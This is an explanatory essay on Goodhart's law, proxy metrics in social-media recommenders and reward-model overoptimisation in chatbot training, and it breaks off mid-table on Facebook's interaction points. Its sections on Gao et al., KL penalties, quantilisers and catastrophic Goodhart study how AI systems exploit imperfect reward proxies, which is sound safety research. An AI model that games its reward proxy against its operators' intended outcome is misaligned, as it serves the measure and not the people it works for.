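# Measured objectives and intended outcomes in deployed algorithms: how they come apart and what has been tried

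## Measures, targets and how a recommender works

Many deployed algorithms choose among options by a number. A social media feed orders posts by how likely the reader is to click or comment. Health systems have picked patients for extra care by their predicted costs, and developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the answers. The operators say they want users to consider their time well spent, the sickest patients to get care, and chatbots to give correct and useful help. These outcomes are hard to measure when the algorithm has to choose, so operators give it a measurable goal instead. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists some familiar substitutes: clicks for what users like, pupils' test scores for how well teachers teach, and arrests for crime. A substitute can work well as long as it rises and falls with the outcome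 the operator wants, but economists and social scientists noticed decades ago that using it as a goal can itself weaken that relationship.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s several central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted as cash alone or as cash plus various kinds of deposit, and each central bank tended to choose the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. Research had encouraged this approach. Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, recall that a 1970 study by Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett had found quite a stable relationship between money and later movements in output and prices.

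By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England at the time, describes the breakdown in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (reposted in 2018). It seemed worst for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets, though the oil shock and a property boom and bust might have explained some of it. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

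Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory. His entry offers two explanations after the fact. First, people whose behaviour the authorities are trying to steer have a reason to adjust to the target. This is also the core of the Lucas critique, a contemporary argument in economics about why past relationships mislead policymakers. Second, authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may bend their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. The relationship can also fail without any change in behaviour, because a measure chosen for having the best past fit owes some of that fit to luck, which does not last. Hartmann and colleagues state the law more bluntly, saying that the regularity "will collapse". The "tend to" in Goodhart's own entry is safer, since the evidence came from one turbulent period.

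The American social scientist Donald Campbell (2011, a reprint of a 1976 paper) came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell stated two "pessimistic laws": the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

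The second law goes further than Goodhart did because it covers damage to the process being measured as well as to the measure. Campbell's example was American police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Some did not record citizens' complaints until an officer had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. Another response damaged the work of the courts as well as the statistic. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

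Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had described a relationship between two economic quantities under government control, and Campbell what happens to institutions, but Strathern's version covers any measure and any target. It is easy to remember but too strong if taken literally, since a click still carries some information about a reader's interests after a feed has begun to rank by clicks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the problem as a matter of degree, in which a metric that can improve a system is optimised so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. In this weaker sense, Goodhart's law means that a measure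 tends to become less informative once someone uses it as a target.

### Four terms and a tutoring contract

One of Campbell's cases involves schools in Texarkana that wanted to help children who had fallen behind. Helping them was the *intended outcome*, meaning what the designers or operators of a system say it is for. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the schools relied on achievement tests. A test score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Campbell thought such tests may well be valuable indicators as long as teachers keep teaching for general competence.

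The schools then hired outside contractors and paid them according to how much each pupil's score rose. This made the score a *target*, the proxy that a system, or the team running it, works to raise. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system selects for high values of the proxy. A school that tries two hundred tutoring methods and keeps the one with the best scores applies far more pressure than a school that tries only two.

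The contractors were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but the contractors had a point about how the goal was worded. A machine-learning system has only the stated goal to work from. Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a neural network means, by definition, adjusting its parameters to reduce a numerical measure of error. The measure is therefore a target from the start, with no earlier period in which it only informs people.

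### One feed request, step by step

A recommender is software that chooses and orders items for a user. Much of the data it uses is *engagement*, which is any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment or share, or time spent watching. The social network X (formerly Twitter) has published the code of its "For You" feed with an unusually plain description. The version that X (2026) released in May clearly shows what happens between opening the app and seeing the first post.

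The system first looks up which accounts the user follows and what they have recently liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. The first is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is posts from everyone else. To search these, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Gathering candidates this way discards most posts before any careful scoring begins. In 2023 Twitter described drawing about 1,500 posts per request from a pool of hundreds of millions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) gives around 500 out of potentially millions as typical for platforms.

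A first round of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from authors or with keywords the user has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering on the post, or following the author. Four are signs of annoyance: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post.

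The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the *ranking score*:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Changing only the weights can reverse the order of two posts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 and ranks higher. If a reply counts only 1, A ranks higher, with 0.11 to B's 0.07.

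After scoring, the system lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. Final filters then remove deleted posts, spam and violent material. A separate component places the advertisements, and the system stores information about the request. The user's next actions join the engagement history that shapes the results of later requests, and such models learn from histories of this kind. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which the system's outputs shape the data on which its operator later trains it.

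By Meta's account, Facebook's feed follows much the same sequence. It gathers the available posts, collects thousands of signals about them, makes predictions, computes a "relevance score", then mixes in recommended posts and ads. Some of Meta's more than 100 prediction models predict things other than engagement. One estimates whether a user would say in a survey that a post was worth their time, and others estimate whether a post is problematic and should appear lower down. X, by contrast, reports that it has simplified its system by removing every hand-built feature and most hand-written rules. It still uses a weighted sum, so it still has to decide what the weights should reward.

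Prediction and selection are separate steps in a recommender. A model can accurately estimate that a user has a 3% chance of replying to a post. The gap between the measure and the intended outcome arises when the feed ranks posts by that estimate, because a user may reply out of delight, out of anger or to correct a mistake.

### Four things that "maximise" can mean

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could mean four different things. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, so its account of practice is well informed, though part of it rests on experience that outsiders cannot check.

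| Level | Who or what uses the metric | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | The company or a team, as an overall goal | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback objective | A team, as its goal over 6–12 months | Change in daily active users, views or quality against users without the new features |
| Launch objective | Whoever decides whether to release a feature, after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
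| Value function objective | The ranking score, at every request | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The two middle levels depend on experiments. In an *A/B test*, the platform randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. Most of these tests are short. To see lasting effects, a platform can keep a *holdout* (Cunningham and colleagues call it a holdback), a group of users who go without a change, or a batch of changes, for many months. Over that span, platforms usually look at *retention*, whether users keep coming back, which companies often count as daily or monthly active users.

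Each level is an imprecise proxy for the one above it. A team puts a weight on predicted comments because it hopes to win the launch test, and it runs the test because it hopes two weeks of clicks will give some indication of a year of retention. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that would maximise long-term retention, because experiments would have to be numerous, large and long, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

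Arguments about platforms go wrong when the two sides are talking about different decisions. A critic says that a company maximises engagement, and a spokesperson answers that the feed also takes account of surveys and quality ratings. Both can be right. Most platforms give quality substantial weight in the ranking score, which gives up some engagement, at least in the short run. But a platform that does this may still use clicks to decide what to launch and active users to judge its year. The claim that its algorithm is designed only to get clicks would then be close to true of launch decisions, though false of the ranking score.

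Researchers usually judge the effect of ranking by comparing it with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Facebook still offers one in a separate tab, with ads. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on such feeds for long periods spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return. In Twitter's experiment, which began in 2016, the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In a Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

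Ranked feeds therefore increase use. It is less clear from these comparisons which part of the ranking is responsible, because the ranked feed is the complete production system, including its quality terms, while the "chronological" feed usually keeps some filters and rules for variety. The comparisons also measured only the effect on readers, not how a different feed would change what others post. And because retention measures only use, it remains unclear whether users think the extra time is well spent.

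The standard used here for that last question is what the operator says the system is for. Meta says that Facebook aims to show people posts they find valuable, and that it wants the app to be valuable to them in the long term, not just at the moment of viewing. It also acknowledges that "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of value. Meta's commercial aim may be different. Revenue and daily active users are common topline goals, and a feed that raised both but left its readers dissatisfied would fail by Meta's public description, even though it might succeed commercially. Using the stated purpose as the standard does not assume that the purpose is sincere or that any shortfall is accidental.

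## How selecting on an imperfect measure separates it from the goal

A feed picks the few highest-scoring posts from hundreds or thousands. This selection can separate the score from the outcome the operator wants, even if nobody games the score and its errors average zero. How far the two separate, and whether harder selection eventually does damage, depends on what the errors are like.

### The best of a thousand posts

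Let G, the goal, be how much a post is really worth to a reader by the operator's own standard, and let M, the measure, be the post's score on the proxy. The difference between them is the error, E:

$$M = G + E$$

Suppose that G and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M is then a fairly good proxy, with a correlation of 0.71 with the goal. The system shows the post with the highest M out of N random posts.

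When N is 1,000, the winner's expected score is about 4.58. A score that high usually takes both a good post and a lucky error. G and E vary equally, so each contributes half the score on average, and the winner's expected worth is only about 2.29. If the system could select on G itself, the winner's expected worth would be about 3.24.

| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected score (M) | Winner's expected worth (G) | Expected worth if the system selected on G |
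|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As N grows, the winning post's worth keeps rising, so readers get better posts. Its score rises faster, so an operator who takes scores at face value will overestimate the post's worth by a growing margin. In this example, selecting on the proxy delivers about 71% of the worth that selecting on the goal would, whatever the value of N.

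Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If goal and error are independent, normal and have mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the error's variance is three times the goal's, for example, the top-scoring option's expected true value is a quarter of its score. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for this effect, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about AI agents, treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome.

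Pulling noisy scores towards the average can change which post ranks first only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose 3 of the first 10 people to see a new post liked it, while 2,000 out of 10,000 liked an older one. The new post has the higher rate, 30% against 20%, but with only ten viewers that may well be luck. The correction would probably put the older post first.

Goodhart's law still holds here in its weaker sense. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between M and G within the top-scoring fraction of posts shrinks to zero as the fraction gets smaller, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising while the correlation fades. It also shows that the goal still rises without limit when goal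 and error depend on each other, provided they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In a normal model, harder selection lowers the goal only if M and G were negatively correlated from the start, so selection alone cannot make a useful proxy harmful.

### Errors with heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The usual example is a power law, where doubling x divides that chance by a fixed number, however large x already is.

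El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how such errors affect selection. In their simplest cases, the goal G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so randomly chosen posts average 0.5. With an exponential error, which is not heavy-tailed, the average G of the selected posts rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. Past that point, M and G are uncorrelated among the remaining posts, so stricter selection neither helps nor harms. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. With a power-law error, the average G rises, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the same as with no selection. They call this the strong form because M and G become negatively correlated among the top posts.

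The drop happens because a very high score can only come from a very large error. Whether a post is worth 0.1 or 0.9 barely affects its chance of passing a cut-off of 100, so the posts that pass are close to a random draw. The negative correlation comes from another property of power laws, which is that errors overshoot a higher minimum by more on average. In one of the examples, errors above any large level x average about 1.67x. A worse post needs a slightly larger error to pass the cut-off, so if it passes, its score tends to be slightly higher.

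A high correlation between M and G gives little protection. In the same example, the correlation is above 0.9999 across all posts, and the goal still collapses under enough selection. As a rough guide for this setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of candidates, where ρ is the correlation. That is about half of all candidates for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Under this guideline, keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows 20 out of 1,500 candidates would need about 0.9999, which no measure of clicks or replies could plausibly reach.

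That guide assumes that a post's worth has a ceiling. If the goal G also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. In one example where the error has the heavier tail, the strong form appears only when the system keeps about one candidate in four million, whereas the limit under the guide would be one in 256. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top posts approaches 1 and harder selection is a good idea. This may be the case for a reader to whom a handful of articles matter far more than all the rest.

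Errors that depend on the goal can do more damage than independent errors, which at worst undo the gain from selecting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance whatever a post is worth, but has a heavier tail for worse posts. Harder selection on M then drives the expected goal down without limit. A feed would resemble this if most hoaxes got hardly any engagement and a few got an enormous amount. Hoaxes would fill the top of the ranking even though the average hoax scored badly.

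Heavier tails are not always worse, however, once goal and error depend on each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where large errors go with low values of the goal. The goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. (They reserve "strong" for cases like this one, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's independent power-law error counts as weak in their terms.)

### Qualities the proxy leaves out

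A proxy can also fail without any luck being involved, because it leaves out something that people care about. Suppose a team has 10 units of effort to divide between q, a quality that the platform measures, and s, a quality that it does not. Both matter, with diminishing returns:

$$G = \sqrt{q} + \sqrt{s}, \qquad q + s = 10$$

If the team starts with 1 unit of effort on q and 9 on s, G = √q + √s is 4. Moving effort from s to q raises G until the split is even, when G is 4.47. After that, each unit moved adds less to √q than it takes from √s, so G falls. With all 10 units on q, G is 3.16, lower than at the start, even though q rose throughout.

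This fits the earlier equation, with M equal to √q and the error equal to −√s. The error is harmful, despite having no heavy tail, because it is highest where the unmeasured quality, s, is lowest.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system a proxy that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a constraint limits how much of them all there can be at once. If the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level, because the system could otherwise reduce it further to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes.

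They then identify two conditions under which this must leave the person badly off, whichever attributes the proxy covers. Roughly, the first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall a long way. When both hold, the person's loss can be arbitrarily large. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough for the first condition. The effort example does not meet the second, because s cannot go below zero, so G never falls below 3.16.

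Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender whose designer values four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designer does best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

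The theorem applies to the limit of optimisation, so it does not estimate when the decline begins. It also depends on a trade-off between measured and unmeasured qualities. A feed with obvious faults, such as showing people the same post twice, can improve on both until those faults are fixed.

In this model, the designer can avoid the loss in two ways. The first is to have the system hold every unmentioned attribute fixed while it improves the others, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the list of such attributes is long and unknown. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever is most valuable at the margin, which in the effort example means rewarding q only up to the even split. Revising the proxy works only if the system changes things slowly enough for the designer to react and does not waste resources along the way.

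### Four kinds of separation

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. In the *regressional* kind, a post reaches the top of the ranking partly because its prediction happened to be too high, as in the example with a thousand posts.

In the *extremal* kind, proxy and goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Google wrote in 2012 that people who watched more YouTube were happier with what they found. This is plausible when comparing a video most people finish with one most people abandon. But Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whose account Thomas and Uminsky relate, says that using watch time rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who believe other media are lying keep watching YouTube.

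*Causal* separation occurs when something else makes the proxy and the goal rise together. People who like an app tend to open it every day. A platform that sends more notifications may get people to open the app more often without making them like it more.

The *adversarial* kind involves other people, who find out what the score rewards and supply it, for instance with fake clicks or bought followers.

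The same feature can produce more than one of the four kinds of Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues use the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Longer answers may be better up to a point and worse beyond it, which would be an extremal effect. Or length may make no difference to quality, and informative answers may just happen to be long, which would be a causal effect. A developer needs ratings of unusually long answers to detect the first, and an experiment that changes only the length to detect the second. The four kinds also do not divide neatly into harmless and harmful ones. Independent noise in the measure causes a regressional effect, which makes the real gain smaller than the measured gain if the noise is normally distributed, but can eliminate the real gain if the noise is heavy-tailed.

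### Rise and fall in learned reward models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in 2022. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots to give answers people approve of. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

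To measure how far the optimised system had moved from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(x) is the probability that the new system gives answer x, and π₀(x) is the probability that the original one does, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the systems behave identically. For picking the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher scores:

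$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both curves, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The αd term also appears in the example with normal errors, where the winner's worth grows almost in proportion to d. The β term has no counterpart in that example. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal separation, as the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

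The score can fall slowly after its peak. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the score under best-of-n selection would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and still be 1.16 with 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both reduced overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

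These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and because the judge was also a model, they do not measure any gap between what people approve of and what they want. Other studies have found the same pattern in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested randomly generated goals and proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how the proxies were generated, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems, but it shows that a fall is common but not inevitable.

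More recent theory asks how much pressure a proxy can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among independent normal draws after seeing comparisons between pairs of them. With D comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log D,\; K)}$$

Raising K far beyond log D therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. More data help only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles log D and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the square root of log D explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. For the smallest proxy models, log D itself fitted about equally well. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, so it does not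 resolve the problem of heavy tails.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more capable AI, one that can bring about a vast range of outcomes and pursues a fixed proxy for how good they are. Under the conditions they assume, a very capable system does worse than one that acts without any information about the world or the goal. Preventing this with a better proxy would require an impractical amount of information about what people want, but limiting the system's capability by the right amount yields good outcomes.

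*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot know in advance the point past which more optimisation makes outcomes worse, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Gao and colleagues' work is a partial counterexample. They chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000. But they could do this only because they had the gold score at every step. Maier and colleagues' argument is much stronger for goals that nobody can measure even occasionally.

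### Ways to limit the pressure

The simplest remedy is early stopping. A developer optimises one measure, checks the results against a better but more expensive measure of the goal, such as a survey, and stops when the second measure no longer improves. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that provably stops before further optimisation makes the true outcome worse, in the kind of simulated world they study. In practice, it is hard to keep the second measure separate, because a team that tries many versions and keeps whichever does best in the survey is optimising for the survey too.

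Another approach is to penalise the system for departing from a baseline policy π₀ that people already consider acceptable. Instead of maximising M alone, the developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[M] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where a larger λ keeps the system closer to the baseline. The solution is to multiply the baseline probability of each option by $e^{M/\lambda}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with normal errors, a λ of 0.5 raises the expected score by 4 and the expected worth by 2.

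Developers often use this penalty when they train chatbots, but Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as early stopping. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the details of training.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the baseline policy has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. A new policy copies the baseline, except that with probability 10/t it picks an option that scores above t. This adds at least about 10 to the expected score. For t = 1,000, the new policy picks such an option 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. For t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 times, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015, while the gain stays the same. If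 scores were normally distributed, the penalty would instead grow with t, because the baseline's chance of scoring above t would shrink much faster.

If the huge scores come from error, such a policy has an excellent expected score but achieves the goal no better than the baseline. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for inputs with extreme scores, the best one they found would have required a large divergence for a tiny gain. They prove that the penalty works as intended when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. Capping the score also rules out this particular failure.

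A quantiliser limits the pressure differently. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), presents it as an alternative to maximising a goal that omits things the operators care about. A quantiliser ranks the options by M but does not take the best one. It picks at random, in proportion to the baseline probabilities, from the top fraction q. No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. If c(x) ≥ 0 is the harm from option x, including harm that M leaves out, it follows that

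$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

With q = 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the baseline for any distribution of errors, including heavy-tailed ones. A quantiliser with this q can make an option at most 100 times as likely as before, whereas the policy that the KL penalty fails to prevent makes some options ten million times as likely when t is 1,000,000.

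This protection lowers performance somewhat. In the normal example, picking at random from the top 1% gives an expected worth of about 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000. As Thomas and Uminsky note, the method also depends on knowing what a safe baseline looks like. A factor of 100 is reassuring if the baseline hardly ever does harm, but much less so if it regularly does a little harm.

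### How closely real feeds fit

The thousand-post example assumes that the candidates are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the error is unrelated to the goal. A feed does choose from about that many candidates, but the error is probably related to the goal. People reply to posts out of anger as well as interest, so a score based on replies is too high for infuriating posts, and averaging over more users would not correct this.

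It is harder to tell whether feeds have heavy tails. A ranking score like X's is a weighted sum of probabilities, so it has a maximum, while raw counts such as views or hours watched do not. Even when the score is capped, the error can have a long tail, because E is M minus G and a few posts that do enormous harm are enough to produce one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring tails in real applications to future research. Until someone measures them in feeds, the theorems on heavy tails are more a reason for caution than a forecast.

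All of these selection models also assume that users stay the same, but a feed can change what its users want and what creators make. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown before. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm measured the user's original taste correctly but underestimated how quickly that taste would shift. Across all versions, test results had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the best test result gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied the user most. The user was invented, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the result as strong evidence about real platforms, but it shows how a test on fixed data can pick a very bad algorithm.

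Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model probably comes closest to a feed's situation. Screen space and attention are limited, so each post shown displaces another, and some of operators' stated goals, such as a healthy community, are very hard to measure. The model's strongest conclusion holds only if an unmeasured quality can fall very far, and a real platform may lose its users or change its proxy well before that happens. The milder pattern, in which the outcome improves at first and then declines, requires only a trade-off and diminishing returns.

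## Choosing what a feed is built to maximise

The staff who run a feed choose its proxy largely by setting the weights in the ranking score. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order of the posts unchanged. If a reply has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 0.5, raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a like by ten.

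A company may give an action a large weight because the action is rare, not because the company values it highly. People like posts much more often than they reply to them, so with equal weights likes would dominate the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers like 3% of the posts they see and reply to 0.3%. With weights of 0.5 for likes and 5 for replies, each adds 0.015 to the average score, so the tenfold difference in weight only makes up for the difference in frequency. A weight is partly a judgement about value and partly a correction for how common the action is, and no one can separate the two from the number alone.

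Companies also change which actions enter the formula or switch to a different main target, as YouTube, Facebook and X have done. Facebook's case has the fullest record because a former employee disclosed internal documents about it.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

For years YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube's 2012 announcement of a new method, compares this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Viewers decide what to click from the title and thumbnail, which may give a poor idea of what is in the video. YouTube decided to make time watched the main signal and keep clicks as a lesser one.

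An invented example shows what the change fixes. A video with a sensational thumbnail gets a click from 20% of the people who see the thumbnail, but they leave after 15 seconds on average. Another video gets a click from only 5%, who stay for six minutes. The first video ranks higher on clicks, by four to one, but lower on expected watch time, with 0.05 minutes per person shown the thumbnail against 0.30 for the second.

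Watch time is also biased, towards longer videos. A one-minute video that fully answers a question and gets a click from 15% of people can earn at most 0.15 minutes per person shown it, so it ranks below the six-minute video even if both contain the same answer. YouTube told creators that it did not matter whether their videos lasted a minute or an hour, as long as the audience stopped clicking away. That would be true of a score based on the share of a video people finish, but not of one that counts minutes. The announcement contains no formula, so the size of the advantage for longer videos is unclear.

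Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, according to a 2021 company blog post by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering. The change had failed by the old target, but YouTube considered the loss worthwhile because it thought viewers were getting more value. Watch time then drew criticism too, including Chaslot's complaint that it rewarded conspiracy theories.

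Goodrow worried that people might stay up late watching videos and later wish they had done something else. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted watch time as "valued" only for videos rated four or five. Most people never fill in the survey, so a model predicts what they would have answered. The prediction is still a proxy, but it can be low for a video that holds people's attention and leaves them dissatisfied.

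### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff never fully worked out why, though they suspected that video and other professionally made content was part of the problem. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for product managers. They had been trying to show people relevant content, and now they were to get friends and relatives interacting more. Zuckerberg wanted to strengthen ties and improve well-being, and cited research that passive viewing was worse for people than interaction. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

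The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reports that Facebook feared users might eventually leave altogether if engagement kept falling. Some staff saw no conflict between the two motives. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," one employee said in a training video.

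Before the announcement, staff spent little more than a month at the end of 2017 building a first measure of "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the episode, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared.

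Staff also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The weights therefore reflected what people found meaningful and also what kept them posting, at a time when Facebook was short of posts. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, thought the research was quite limited, because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

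The resulting scale for the first half of 2018 looked like this:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
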